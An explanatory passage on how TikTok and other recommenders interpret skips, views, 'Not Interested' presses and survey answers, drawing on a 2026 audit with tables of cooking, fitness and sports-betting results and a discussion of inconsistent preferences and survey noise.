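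In a newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested skips directly, controlling TikTok's mobile app on simulated phones instead of using the website. They also found a way to copy one account's viewing history to several others, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently.

The researchers first used an account to watch every cooking video in its feed and skip everything else after 0.2 to 2 seconds. They then gave its history to six new accounts, two for each of three behaviours, and recorded the next 200 videos each account received.

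| Behaviour | Share of cooking videos |
|---|---|
| Keep watching cooking videos | 30.5% |
| Skip every video | 16% |
| Watch cooking videos, then press "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the number of cooking videos, and pressing the button cut it by 84%. The accounts watched each cooking video before pressing the button, so TikTok evidently gave the explicit rejection more weight than the view. To find the button, though, a user has to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

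The drop from 30.5% to 16% doesn't prove that TikTok treats a skip as a negative signal. The accounts that skipped cooking videos also stopped watching them, which removed a positive signal. That alone could have reduced the share, as it would in OneRec-V2. These accounts also skipped everything else, so they showed no preference for another subject. For a real user who skipped cooking videos and watched gardening ones, the share of cooking videos might fall faster.

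Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. The researchers point out that these results don't contradict users who complain that the button fails. It can reduce how often a subject appears and still leave more of it than people expect after asking not to see it.

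In a final stage, some accounts resumed watching videos on the subject they had been rejecting. The researchers counted a "relapse" if such an account then received significantly more of those videos than an account that kept rejecting them.

| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

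This is sensible if the user has changed their mind about cooking, but less welcome if someone trying to stop gambling watches a few betting videos in a weak moment.

### When watching isn't approval

That case is an example of inconsistent preferences, which Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan raised as a problem for recommenders in 2022. People may want one thing on reflection and choose another in the moment, like someone who would prefer healthy food but eats whatever snacks are on the table. A recommender that learns only from their choices will keep recommending what they choose in the moment. Cen and colleagues distinguish users with inconsistent preferences, who keep watching videos they would rather not have been shown, from strategic users, who skip videos they enjoy to get a better feed.

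In the worst case, people skip the videos they value more often than the ones they don't. Suppose a person sees 100 videos and, on reflection, would be glad to have been shown 50 of them. Those 50 tend to start slowly, and the other 50 are hard to look away from.

| | Skipped | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to have been shown it | 20 | 30 |
| Would rather not have been shown it | 10 | 40 |

This person wanted two-thirds of the videos they skipped, compared with 43% of those they watched. A system that treated each skip as a rejection and each view as approval would steadily replace the videos they valued with the ones they regretted. Changing the dwell threshold wouldn't necessarily help, because the gripping videos might be more likely to pass any threshold.

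The usual reply is that what people say is unreliable too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may answer surveys at random. If a share $\varepsilon$ of people choose "yes" or "no" by chance, and a share $t$ of the others would say yes, the survey records

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,t+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

When 5% of attentive viewers find a video inappropriate and 10% of people answer yes or no at random, the survey result is 9.5%, nearly double the right figure. But if every video gets the same share of random answers, the videos that more attentive viewers object to will still get more objections, given enough answers. Viewing data is also distorted, because some videos keep people watching against their wishes. Collecting more of it can't correct for this, since the additional views are affected in the same way.

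Other errors in surveys don't average out. People may answer as the person they would like to be, and say they want documentaries they never finish. Their answers also depend on the question. Cunningham and colleagues list several that platforms have used, including whether a post was worth the viewer's time and whether they want more or fewer posts like it. A post about a celebrity quarrel could match someone's interests and still not be worth their time, so Facebook's question about interests would miss the regret that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe. Cunningham and colleagues also report that, on several platforms, the same survey model performed differently on different types of content.

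Instagram users more often skipped videos that matched their declared interests, but they also liked those videos more often. The extra skips might suggest that people didn't really have the interests they declared, but the extra likes would then be odd. It can be hard to decide which signal to believe.
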